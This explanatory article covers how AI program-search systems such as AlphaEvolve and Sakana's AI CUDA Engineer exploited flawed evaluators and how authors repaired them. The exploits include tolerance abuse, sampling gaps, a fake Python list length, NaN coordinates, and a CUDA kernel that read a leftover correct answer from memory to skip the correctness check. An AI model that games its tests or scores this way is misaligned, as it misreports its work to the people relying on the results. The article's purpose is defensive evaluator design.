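Georgiev and colleagues say they ensured that no locally optimal packing could contain overlapping pieces. Their printed formula, with a weight of one on the area, doesn't seem to guarantee this for corner contacts. The code may differ from the formula, since they also describe the penalty as "big". In any case, spreading the pieces slightly apart in a slightly larger container would remove a shallow overlap, so such an overlap would threaten a record only if the record's margin were tiny.

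Large weights can also cause problems. If a small violation incurs an enormous penalty, the search can no longer pass through slightly invalid arrangements to reach better valid ones, which was the reason for using a soft penalty.

A score can also use a gate for one rule and a penalty for another. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n × n grid so that exactly one cell in each row and each column stays uncovered. The team minimized the number of tiles plus a penalty. The penalty was infinite if any tiles overlapped. Otherwise, it was the sum of |1 − u| over all rows and columns, where u is the number of uncovered cells in that row or column.

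This penalty is large enough to stop the obvious cheat of deleting a tile. Removing an a × b tile from a valid tiling saves one tile but uncovers ab cells, each counted once in its row and once in its column, so the penalty rises by 2ab, which is at least 2. Covering the whole grid with one tile is a more tempting cheat. It leaves no uncovered cell in any of the n rows and n columns, so the penalty is 2n and the total score is 2n + 1. An easy valid tiling uses 2n − 2 tiles, so the single tile scores only three points worse. The best valid tilings use far fewer tiles when n is large, and AlphaEvolve found them for every n that is a perfect square.

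### A score that proves validity

For one problem in number theory, the team wrote a soft penalty under which cheating can never produce a positive score. A whole number is *square-free* if no perfect square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 33 is square-free, but 50 is not because 25 divides it. Erdős asked how large a set A of numbers between 1 and N can be if ab + 1 is never square-free for any a and b in A. One solution is the set of all numbers in that range that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25. For any two such numbers, ab + 1 leaves the same remainder as 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, so 25 divides it.

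The score was |A|/N, the share of the numbers from 1 to N that are in the set, minus the number of bad pairs. Georgiev and colleagues describe the bad pairs as those where ab + 1 is *not* square-free. This appears to be reversed, because the problem requires ab + 1 not to be square-free, so a bad pair is one where it *is*. The mistake is probably only in the text. If it had been in the code, the remainder-7 set would have scored very badly, but AlphaEvolve found that set easily.

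When the condition is stated correctly, any positive score proves that the set is valid. Because |A|/N is at most 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, a set with any bad pairs scores zero or less. For N = 1,000, the remainder-7 set has 40 members and scores 0.04. Adding the number 1 would raise |A|/N by 0.001, but it would create at least one bad pair, because 1 × 32 + 1 = 33 is square-free.

This score ranks every nonempty valid set above every invalid one, as a hard gate would. Unlike a gate, it also ranks the invalid sets, so a set with 400 bad pairs scores higher than a similar one with 500. The same method works whenever the value has a known maximum and the violation comes in whole units, provided the penalty for one unit is at least as large as the whole range of the value. It works less well for overlaps and distances, which can be arbitrarily small.

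AlphaEvolve found nothing better than the remainder-7 set. The score was probably not the reason, because another mathematician had proved shortly before the paper appeared that this set is the best possible for all sufficiently large N.

### Google Cloud's advice on correctness

Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve users recommends both gates and penalties, and its pages don't fully agree. One page tells users to keep correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong or infeasible candidate fails however well it performs otherwise. Google Cloud calls this the primary defense against candidates that game the metric. But another page, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a score that shows how close a candidate is to a feasible solution guides the search better than a pass or fail result. It recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that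 passes four of five tests. If the evaluator returned no score, AlphaEvolve would ignore the program and lose useful feedback.

Both pages make a valid point, but simply adding a speed score to the test score can favor incorrect programs. A program that fails the fifth test loses 0.2, but it still scores higher overall if the time saved adds more than 0.2. A safer score uses the idea from the square-free problem. While any test fails, the score is the share of tests passed, regardless of speed. Once all the tests pass, the score is 1 plus a bonus for speed. Partial credit then guides the search toward correct programs, and no incorrect program can outrank a correct one.

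A failing program's score also has to be lower than any score a working program could get. Google Cloud suggests returning a large negative number, such as −10,000 or −100,000, for code that doesn't run or that breaks a policy. But if the user scores working programs by minus their latency in milliseconds, as Google's example does, a correct program that takes 12 seconds scores −12,000, which is worse than a crash scored at −10,000.

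When candidates violate a soft constraint because doing so raises their score, Google Cloud advises users to increase the penalty weight substantially. If the violations continue, it advises adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. But the problem description doesn't affect the ranking, so a candidate that violates the constraint will still rank first if the penalty weight is too low.

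### Several goals at once

Users often want a program that is accurate, fast and light on memory. FunSearch could optimize only one metric, while AlphaEvolve can handle several. Google Cloud describes two ways to do it and recommends that beginners start with a weighted sum such as

score = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × latency − w₃ × memory.

The user first has to put the metrics on comparable scales. Suppose a program has an accuracy of 0.95 and a latency of 120 milliseconds. If the user subtracts the latency from the accuracy, the program scores −119.05. A program that is never right but takes 119 milliseconds scores higher, at −119. Google also advises against ratios such as accuracy divided by the product of latency and memory, because they are numerically unstable and the score shoots up when the denominator gets close to zero.

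Even with sensible scales, AlphaEvolve may increase one easy component of the score and neglect the others. Google Cloud tells users to lower that component's weight, and says that calibrating the weights may take two or three trial runs. It also recommends calculating the total score for a few imagined outcomes beforehand, which would have caught the problem in the latency example. Trial runs can show that a weight produces silly programs, but the user has to decide how many milliseconds a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

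The other way is to return each metric separately. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program for each metric and maintains a *Pareto frontier*, which is the set of programs that no other program *dominates*. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The system draws parents from programs that do well on different metrics, so a slow but accurate program can survive alongside a fast but inaccurate one.

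Google Cloud recommends using only three to five metrics, because with too many, almost every program is undominated. If the metrics were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one of two random programs dominates the other, by beating it on every metric, would be 2^(1−m) for m metrics. This is 25% for three metrics, about 6% for five, and 0.2% for ten. Real metrics are usually somewhat related, so these figures are only a rough guide.

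Separate metrics also help people notice a misleading score. Some participants in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues added secondary "cross-check" metrics, and one asked for the best score with no violations. A separate column for violations reveals those that a large gain could hide in a single total. The researchers suggest that interfaces support Pareto fronts to help people diagnose such problems.

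When a user can recognize a better result but can't write a formula for it, Google Cloud suggests building a score from comparisons. An expert picks the better output in each of a set of pairs. The user then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for two-way choices, to those picks and uses the fitted formula as the metric. The formula gives the same candidate the same score every time and needs no person during the run. However, it is based only on outputs the expert has compared, and a successful search will produce outputs unlike any of them.

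### Scores that favor trivial answers

A score can be correct, smooth and hard to cheat, and still lead the search to a known answer. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search sometimes moves toward stable, trivial solutions, and they think an evaluator that avoids this is key to finding new results.

This happened in their attempt to disprove Sidorenko's conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture says that for any bipartite graph H (one whose vertices split into two groups, with edges only between the groups), no large network contains fewer copies of H than a random network with the same density of connections. A random network gives exact equality. If the conjecture is true, or if counterexamples are rare, nearly every change to a random network makes the score worse, so the search gets stuck there. The team added a penalty for networks close to random. In a separate search for a counterexample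 to Borcea's conjecture, which concerns the roots of polynomials, they penalized candidates that resembled the known examples.

Neither search found a counterexample. Both conjectures may be true, so these failures don't tell us whether the penalties helped. Such penalties might also steer the search away from a real counterexample if it lies close to the trivial solution. On another conjecture about polynomials, the best candidates all had their roots near the edge of a disk. The team forced some roots away from the edge to see the next-best constructions.

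Collapsing a shape can also produce trivial answers. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance. The team measured the error as how much the best four distances at each vertex differed, but bunching the vertices together makes many distances nearly equal without solving the problem. They scaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the error stays the same, shrinking that side from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the divided error 100 times larger. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians had already achieved, but none with four.

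## Tolerances and approximations that let false solutions score

A penalty works only if the evaluator detects the violation, and computer arithmetic makes that harder. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and two lengths that should be equal often differ in the last digit. An evaluator that required exact equality would reject correct solutions, so most authors accept errors up to a small limit, called the *tolerance*. They also replace conditions that should hold everywhere with checks at a finite number of points.

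A search run will favor any candidate that gains from a tolerance or an approximation in the evaluator. Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, wrote in a November blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that AlphaEvolve is extremely good at finding exploits in the team's verification code, such as degenerate solutions and approximate ones that scored too well.

### Polygons with crowded corners

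One of his examples is Erdős's polygon problem, where every vertex must have four others at the same distance from it. The team's first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between their distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

A stricter tolerance would not have helped, as a small example shows. Four points close together on a circle of diameter 1 and four more directly opposite form a convex polygon. If neighboring points in each group are s apart, each vertex's distances to the four vertices on the far side differ by at most about 4.5s². With s = 10⁻⁵, the differences are below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ reports a counterexample. If the author makes the tolerance a hundred times stricter, the evaluator still reports one when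 the points in each group are ten times closer together.

The repaired score, described in the previous section, divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, s. The team doesn't explain why it chose the square, but the example suggests a reason. The error there is about 4.5s², so dividing by s alone would leave about 4.5s, and crowding the points together could still push the score toward zero. Dividing by s² leaves about 4.5 however close the points get.

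### Conditions checked only at sample points

The irregular functions that spoiled the team's first problem exploited numerical integration. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe these functions in detail, but a simple example shows how one could work. Suppose the evaluator estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by averaging the function's values at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of zero, but the evaluator returns 1. Real exploits could be subtler, because the score was a ratio and an error in the numerator or the denominator could raise it.

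The team could tell that the scores were wrong because they exceeded 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved to be an upper bound on the constant in this problem. The best known example reached only 0.37, so an inflated score between 0.37 and 0.411 would have looked like a discovery.

Step functions, which the team would use if it tried again, remove the approximation. The evaluator has to compute the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. When all the steps have the same width, this overlap changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of that width. Its smallest value therefore occurs at one of those multiples or at an end of the allowed range, where the evaluator can compute it with a finite sum, so it cannot miss a lower value between sample points.

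An evaluator can calculate exactly and still score the wrong quantity. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe *ThetaEvolve*, a search system built on OpenEvolve that also trains its language model during the run. While preparing it, they found a mistake in the published AlphaEvolve evaluator for a related problem, in which the function may take negative values. The inequality concerns the largest absolute value of the function's overlap with its own mirror image, but the code found the largest value first and then took its absolute value. If the overlap ranges from −3 to 1, the correct answer is 3 and the code gives 1. Since the aim was to make this number small, a candidate could have a deep negative trough without worsening its score.

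With the correct formula, the step functions behind AlphaEvolve's reported record of 1.4557 and the older record of 1.4581 both score substantially worse. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions of the formula, which differ in where the absolute value is placed, as separate problems. For the correct version, they report an improvement from 1.4993 to 1.4688.

They warn in general about evaluators that replace a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a check at separate points. For example, (x − 0.5001)(x − 0.5009) is negative between 0.5001 and 0.5009, but a check at every multiple of 0.001 finds only positive values. If the function's slope never exceeds L in size and the sample points are h apart, the function can drop at most Lh/2 below the lower of two neighboring sample values. An evaluator can therefore guarantee that the function is never negative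 by requiring every sampled value to be at least Lh/2. This margin also rejects some functions that are positive everywhere but come close to zero.

### Sofas that pass through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. A candidate specifies a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator starts with a shape that fills the corridor and removes every point that would leave the corridor at any time along the path. The score is the remaining area.

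If the evaluator checks only the listed positions, a candidate can raise its score by listing few of them. At the extreme, it lists one position before the corner and one after it, rotated by a quarter turn. A 1 × 10 rectangle fits in the corridor at both positions, so it scores 10, although the largest shape that can make the turn has an area of about 2.2195. The same fault, called clipping, occurs in video games when a fast object passes through a thin wall between two frames.

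Tao says the team prevented this with a score that counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. With a *conservative score* like this, approximation errors can lower a candidate's result but never raise it.

A rough calculation shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a shape 3 units long makes its quarter turn in 100 equal steps of 0.9 degrees. Its ends are 1.5 units from the center, so each step moves them by about 0.024. Ignoring any sliding, no point is ever more than about 0.012, or half a step, from its place in the nearest listed position. The evaluator can safely count the points that stay at least 0.012 from every wall at every listed position. This trims a thin strip off a valid sofa. With 10,000 steps, the strip is a hundred times thinner, but the evaluation takes about a hundred times as long.

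With the conservative score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best shape for the original problem. For a version where the sofa must turn both left and right, it came within 1.5% of the best known shape before the team stopped the run.

In three dimensions, the sofa has to pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors were hard to control and often became very large after thousands of intersections. The team instead represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path so that each step was very small, and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. By this conservative count, AlphaEvolve's best design has a volume of at least 1.81, about 0.03 below its estimated volume of 1.84. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimated volumes of the two earlier designs,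 1.739 and 1.770.

Conservative scoring can also save work. Many problems about functions require choosing how finely to divide the range, and Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose worked quite well, provided the score allowed for the worst error that the choice could cause. If the evaluator ignored this error, AlphaEvolve could choose the grid that most inflated a candidate's score. Subtracting the worst possible error lowers the score more for a coarse grid than for a fine one.

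### Cylinders that are almost parallel

In the search for seven mutually touching cylinders, the evaluator had to calculate the distance between each pair of axes. The standard formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. For lines that are almost parallel, it divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors dominate the result. At an angle of 10⁻¹⁵ radians, rounding alone can change the divisor by around 10%. Such errors could give a candidate a calculated distance of 2 when the true distance is different.

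Georgiev and colleagues guarded against this by requiring all the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100. They don't say whether a candidate had already used the loophole or whether they foresaw it.

The check works because nearly parallel cylinders look like equal discs when viewed end-on, and at most three equal discs can all touch each other. If seven nearly parallel cylinders all touch each other, most of the contacts must be far away, where the small differences in direction have closed the gaps. Two axes at an angle of one millionth of a radian must run for a million units to close a gap of one unit. The cube excludes these arrangements, along with any genuine solution whose contacts don't all fit inside it. That is probably a small loss, because the search still found a seven-cylinder arrangement inside the cube.

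### A score that cut corners

In the triangle-density problem, the evaluator was wrong in how it filled the gaps between the objects the candidate produced. The objects were all valid, and the evaluator measured each one correctly.

The *edge density* ρ of a graph is the share of all pairs of vertices that are joined, and its *triangle density* is the share of all triples that form triangles. For each ρ, there is a smallest possible triangle density C(ρ) in very large graphs. It is zero up to ρ = 1/2, because a graph whose vertices form two equal groups, with every edge running between the groups, has no triangles. Three equal groups give ρ = 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9, which is also the minimum. Razborov proved the formula for all the values in between:

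C(ρ) = (t − 1)(t − 2s)(t + s)² / (t²(t + 1)²), where s = √(t(t − ρ(t + 1))) and t is 1/(1 − ρ) rounded down.

Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve. Each candidate returned 100 lists of numbers, each encoding a graph. The evaluator calculated the edge density and triangle density of each graph, plotted the 100 points, joined them in order with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make this area as small as possible. In the prompt, the researchers asked only for 100 lists of real numbers and didn't say what the problem was.

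Before long, the area under AlphaEvolve's points was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct score. Joining two points with a straight line assumes that the graphs along the line exist, and many of them don't. Between 1/2 and 2/3 the true curve bulges upward. At ρ = 0.6, the line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) has a height of

(0.6 − 0.5) × (2/9)/(1/6) = 0.1333.

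For the true minimum, 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so t = 2 and s = √(2 × (2 − 1.8)) = 0.6325. The formula then gives

C(0.6) = (2 − 1.2649) × (2.6325)² / 36 = 0.1415.

A graph with three groups containing about 43.9%, 43.9% and 12.3% of the vertices reaches this value, and no graph goes lower. The line therefore gives a triangle density about 6% below this minimum. The curve has similar bulges between 2/3 and 3/4, between 3/4 and 4/5, and so on. The best way to cheat is to place points only where the bulges meet, and AlphaEvolve learned to choose its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could.

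The gain from this is small. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the area under the curve is 7/360 and the area under the line is 1/54, a difference of 1/1080. Across all the bulges, the total reduction is about 0.0013 on an area of about 0.21, or 0.6%. The team caught the error because it knew the right answer. On an open problem, an improvement of 0.6% over the best known value would look like an ordinary success. AlphaEvolve found the loophole from the score alone, without knowing what the problem was.

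The repair uses two facts about graphs. First, adding edges never destroys a triangle, so C(ρ) never decreases as ρ grows. Second, C(ρ) rises at most three times as fast as ρ. In a graph with n vertices, each new edge belongs to fewer than n triangles. Raising the edge density by δ takes about δn²/2 new edges, which create at most δn³/2 triangles. There are about n³/6 triples of vertices, so the triangle density rises by at most 3δ.

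Each graph that a candidate produces has an edge density ρ₁ and a triangle density t₁. The true minimum is at most t₁ to the left of ρ₁, by the first fact, and at most t₁ + 3(ρ − ρ₁) to the right, by the second. The new evaluator draws these two lines from every point, a horizontal one to the left and one with slope 3 to the right, and measures the area that lies below all of them. Each line is on or above the true curve, so the measured area is never smaller than the true area.

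With only the two points (1/2, 0) and (2/3, 2/9), the new score gives a height at ρ = 0.6 of 0.3 from the left-hand point and 0.2222 from the right-hand one. It uses the smaller, which is still well above the true value of 0.1415. Only an actual graph near ρ = 0.6 with fewer triangles can lower it.

The new score always overstates the area a little. For 100 perfect points evenly spaced between 1/2 and 1, the excess is about 0.0007, roughly half of what a candidate could falsely gain under the old score. The excess shrinks as the number of points grows. AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve with this evaluator.

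### What a tolerance is worth in circle packing

Several search systems have competed for the largest sum of radii in the 26-circle packing problem. Wang and colleagues point out that these systems don't all use the same tolerance, so they have been solving slightly different problems.

In a good packing most circles touch their neighbors, and rounding makes some touching pairs appear to overlap by around 10⁻¹⁶. A small tolerance keeps the evaluator from rejecting such packings. But if the evaluator ignores overlaps up to ε, a valid packing can be 'improved' by adding ε/2 to every radius. For 26 circles, this increases the sum of the radii by 13ε, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ when ε = 10⁻⁶. If circles may also stick out of the square by ε, enlarging the whole arrangement slightly before adding to the radii raises the gain to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

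Whether this matters depends on the margin between one record and the next:

| System | Tolerance in its evaluator | Reported sum of radii | Margin over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier record | Not stated | 2.634 | |
| AlphaEvolve | Zero | 2.63586276 | 0.0019 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | 2.63598283 | 0.00012 |
| ThetaEvolve | 10⁻⁶, then smaller radii | 2.63598308 | 0.00000025 |

Tolerance does not explain the first two margins. ShinkaEvolve could have gained about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ from a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, but it beat AlphaEvolve by about 75 times that much, and it also reported a second value at zero tolerance. The last margin is about sixty times smaller than the possible gain from a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so ThetaEvolve's claim depends entirely on how its developers rechecked the packing.

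Wang and colleagues shrank the circles, and they note that their result still beats AlphaEvolve's even if they subtract 10⁻⁶ from every radius, which is enough to remove any violation the evaluator could have let through. They are correct, since this subtraction lowers their best score under the tolerance from 2.6359857 to about 2.63596. But 2.63596 is below ShinkaEvolve's value. The 2.63598308 in the table must come from a smaller reduction. If it describes the same packing, they reduced each radius by only about 10⁻⁷ on average, so the search had used only part of the tolerance.

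Even then, the sources don't establish which of the packings in the last two rows is better. *ThetaEvolve* gives ShinkaEvolve's record as 2.63598283 in its main table and as 2.635983283 in an appendix, and ThetaEvolve's own value lies between the two. One of the ShinkaEvolve figures may contain a typing error, or they may be its values at different tolerances.

Improving the later digits of a packing record probably doesn't matter much for mathematics. AlphaEvolve's first published packing had deliberately shortened coordinates because earlier records gave only three decimal places. Others then improved the later digits, and a brief new AlphaEvolve run improved them again. Georgiev and colleagues think further gains of this kind depend largely on how much computation someone is willing to use.

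*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes Discovery Loop, a more recent system that avoids the tolerance problem by keeping the checker separate. Discovery Loop is about 400 lines long and had a language model repeatedly rewrite a packing program, at a total cost of $27.72. The checker shares no code with the packing program. It tests for overlaps with zero tolerance, adds up the radii again, and shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding errors. The shrinking is needed because the overlap test still rounds to about 16 digits, even though the code adds no allowance of its own.

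For 26 and 32 circles, Discovery Loop matched the records or fell short by at most 10⁻⁶. It set ten records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, and Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998, accepted them. These improvements range from 0.125 to 0.288, thousands of times more than any of the tolerances above could explain.

They provide less evidence about the search, however. According to Sander's results, the simple starting program beat all ten records before the language model had changed anything. The old records also seem to have been weak. The best sum for 102 circles must be at least as large as the best for 101, because a tiny extra circle always fits into a gap. Yet the old record was 5.164 for 101 circles and only 5.055 for 102, and those for 103, 105 and 106 were also below 5.164.

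### Exact arithmetic and intervals

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic in place of floating-point numbers, with worst-case bounds wherever a measurement is uncertain.

*Exact arithmetic* represents numbers as whole numbers or fractions and never rounds. It suits circle packing well. Two circles are disjoint if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

and checking this takes only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every floating-point number is already a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a checker can convert a finished packing without changing it. For 26 circles there are 325 pairs and 104 distances to walls, which a laptop can check exactly in well under a second. There is little excuse for publishing a record packing that passes only with a tolerance.

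Fractions slow down long calculations, because squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits. If a program starts with 1/3 and squares the result 20 times, the denominator has about half a million digits. Fractions also can't exactly represent most square roots, angles or solutions of equations. The candidate can still search using fast floating-point arithmetic, because only the evaluator's last check has to be exact.

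The user can sometimes choose a different quantity that is easier to compute exactly. Georgiev and colleagues did this when studying how high a certain kind of wave on a sphere can peak relative to its average size. Finding the peak takes a lot of computation, so they began with another measure of unevenness, based on the average fourth power of the wave's height, which a known formula gives exactly from the numbers that describe the wave. This made the search a related but different problem, so a good score doesn't settle the original question.

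*Interval arithmetic* still rounds, but it tracks the error by storing each number as a lower and an upper limit. For example, a number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square between 1.9881 and 2.0164. The program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the true value lies between them. If the search maximizes a score, the evaluator returns the lower limit, so rounding can't raise a candidate's score above its true value.

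Every operation now takes at least two calculations, but the more serious problem is that the intervals widen. If the program subtracts the number above from itself but treats the two copies as unrelated, it gets an interval from −0.01 to 0.01 instead of zero. After thousands of steps, an interval may be too wide to decide anything. That is still better than the solid-shape software in the sofa problem, whose errors grew without any reliable limit on their size. Intervals also can't confirm that two circles touch exactly, because the interval for the gap between them will contain small negative numbers. The author then has to shrink the circles or reject the packing.

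An evaluator can also reject doubtful cases without calculating intervals. In the "happy ending" problem, where the aim was to avoid convex polygons, the evaluator had to decide on which side of a line each point lies. Rounding makes this unreliable when three points are almost in line, so Georgiev and colleagues returned a score of minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three points formed too thin a triangle. This rule guards against false scores, but it also rejects any valid solution that needs such points.

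The team measured area in two ways for the Kakeya needle problem, in which thin triangles have to cover as little area as possible. A geometry library calculated the area covered by the overlapping triangles, and the team checked the result by sampling many points and counting how many were covered. A loophole in one method is unlikely to work in the other. But with a million random points in a unit square, an estimate of an area of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.0004, so sampling would catch a large exploit but miss one as small as those in circle packing.

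### From a near-solution to an exact one

Sometimes a search can only approximate a solution, and a mathematical argument is needed to make it exact. In the kissing-number problem, the score was the total overlap between spheres. This total can reach zero if every sphere has some room to spare. Otherwise, according to Georgiev and colleagues, a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for simple mathematical results to turn the arrangement into an exact one. Ordinary floating-point numbers just below 2 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so measuring such a small overlap requires more digits of precision.

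One simple result of this kind replaces the spheres with a list of points. Suppose no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is from the origin. Then spheres that touch the central sphere in the directions of these points don't overlap.

To see why, take any two of the points and draw the triangle they form with the origin. The side between the two points is at least as long as either of the other sides. The angle opposite the longest side is the largest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. Spheres of equal size that touch the same central sphere do not overlap exactly when their directions are at least 60 degrees apart.

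This removes the need for each center to be at a distance of exactly 2, which rounded coordinates can almost never achieve. A mathematician can multiply the coordinates by a large number, round them to whole numbers, and compare squared distances exactly. For 593 spheres, this means checking 175,528 pairs. If they all pass, the arrangement is proven valid regardless of its original score.

The rounding only works if the arrangement has a little slack. Six equal circles fit around a seventh in the plane with no slack, because the angle between neighbors is exactly 60 degrees. This arrangement would pass the test only if the origin and each pair of neighboring points formed an equilateral triangle with whole-number coordinates at all three corners. No such triangle exists in the plane, so this method can never confirm the arrangement, even though it is valid.

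The seven cylinders have no slack either, because every pair has to touch exactly. Here the proof has to show that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one, without writing it down. For example, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, so some number between them has a square of exactly 2. For many equations in many unknowns, the corresponding theorems need bounds on how quickly the equations change near the approximate solution. The mathematicians who first proved that seven cylinders can touch had to do calculations like this. Georgiev and colleagues say similar techniques could be applied to AlphaEvolve's arrangement, but don't report having done so.

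## Flaws in test code and in language-model judges

Because an evaluator runs the candidate's code, a score can be false even when the formula is right and the arithmetic is exact. Evaluators that use a language model as a judge have a similar weakness, because the candidate can influence the model's input.

### A list with a false length

The fake list that a mathematician described to Bäuerle and colleagues takes only a few lines of Python. A program can define a type that inherits from the built-in list and replaces only the function that reports the length. Suppose an evaluator checks a set of points for forbidden patterns and scores the set by its length. A fake list could hold three valid points and report a length of 1,000. It would pass the check, because a loop over the list visits only the three real points. It would also pass Python's usual type test, which treats the new type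 as a kind of list.

A stricter test, which accepts only the built-in type itself, rejects the fake list. But the points inside could also be fakes, such as numbers with their own definition of "less than".

Even ordinary floating-point numbers can cause trouble, because they include a value called NaN, for "not a number", and every test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to something comes out false. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator rejects a packing if two centers are closer than the sum of the radii, or if a circle crosses a wall. A candidate could give one circle a radius of 1,000 and use NaN for both coordinates of its center. Every test for a violation would come out false, and the packing would score over 1,000. The same candidate fails if the evaluator instead accepts a packing only when the distance between every two centers is at least the sum of their circles'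 radii.

The general defense is to separate running a candidate from scoring it:

1. Start the candidate in a new process with limits on time and memory, no network connection, and no access to the evaluator's files.
2. Have it write its answer as plain text, then end the process.
3. In a second process, read the text and reject anything that isn't a finite number of the expected kind.
4. Recompute the score from these numbers, and ignore any score or length that the candidate reports.

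Only the three points of the fake list would reach the second process, so the candidate would score 3.

This works well for mathematical constructions, because the evaluator can examine the finished object. It is harder to apply to code being optimized for speed, because the running time isn't part of the output and the evaluator has to measure it while the code runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a search system for this kind of problem, the AI CUDA Engineer. It writes *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors, using Nvidia's CUDA platform. The system translates an operation written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a kernel and then evolves the kernel to run faster. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures the kernel's speed.

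In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system of that name on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250, and a few operations had speedups of 50 times or more. They also published more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

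The kernels were public, so outsiders could check them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of them and found a flaw in the evaluation code. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that third-party analysis failed to verify the claimed speedups. By February 24, four days after the announcement, Sakana had issued a statement admitting that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

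Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports a common exploit that fits this description, though it may not be the one in Sakana's code. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator finds the right answer in reused memory. This can happen when the evaluator runs the PyTorch version, copies the correct answer elsewhere, and releases the memory that held it. When the kernel then allocates memory for its own output, it gets the same block, which still contains the correct answer because it was never erased. The kernel returns the block unchanged, the comparison succeeds, and the measured time is close to zero.

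An evaluator can prevent this by running the candidate before the reference, or by filling the free memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs. Varying the inputs alone isn't enough, because if the reference runs first on each new input, the leftover answer is still correct.

A rough calculation can also expose a kernel that does nothing. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 4-byte numbers takes up about 67 megabytes. Reading one matrix from memory and writing another moves 134 megabytes, which takes about 45 microseconds on a processor that can move 3 terabytes a second. If a kernel appears to do this in 5 microseconds, something is probably wrong with the test. *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for checking whether performance claims make sense. This kind of check only catches exploits that report impossible speeds, so a false speedup of 1.5 times would usually pass.

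### Correct kernels with meaningless speedups

Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in September 2025. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also describes faults in the KernelBench tasks themselves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had found about 40 problematic tasks less than a week before Sakana's original announcement.

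The researchers ran a newer version of their system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, nearly 90 by their lists, the average fell to 1.49 times. If both figures are plain averages, the speedup on the contaminated tasks averaged a little over 5 times.

One of these tasks was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication, including the zeros. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas multiplying each row by its diagonal entry takes about 17 million. The evolved kernel used this shortcut and ran 51 times faster, but any competent programmer could have made the same change in PyTorch.

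Another task ended with a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each list had only one number, so the result was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The kernel had 1.0 hard-coded as its result and ran 124 times faster. The published code still contains the loops for the earlier steps, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler can remove them.

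Both kernels return the right answer, so a better correctness check wouldn't reject either of them. The fault is in the comparison. In the first case the baseline was needlessly slow, and in the second the task didn't require the work it appeared to require.

The researchers used four numerical tests to find other bad tasks. For example, they excluded any task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel that returns only zeros can pass if the tolerance is 0.01. For about 60 of the excluded tasks, the only fault they list is an inefficient baseline, which they identified using a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore depends heavily on that model's judgment.

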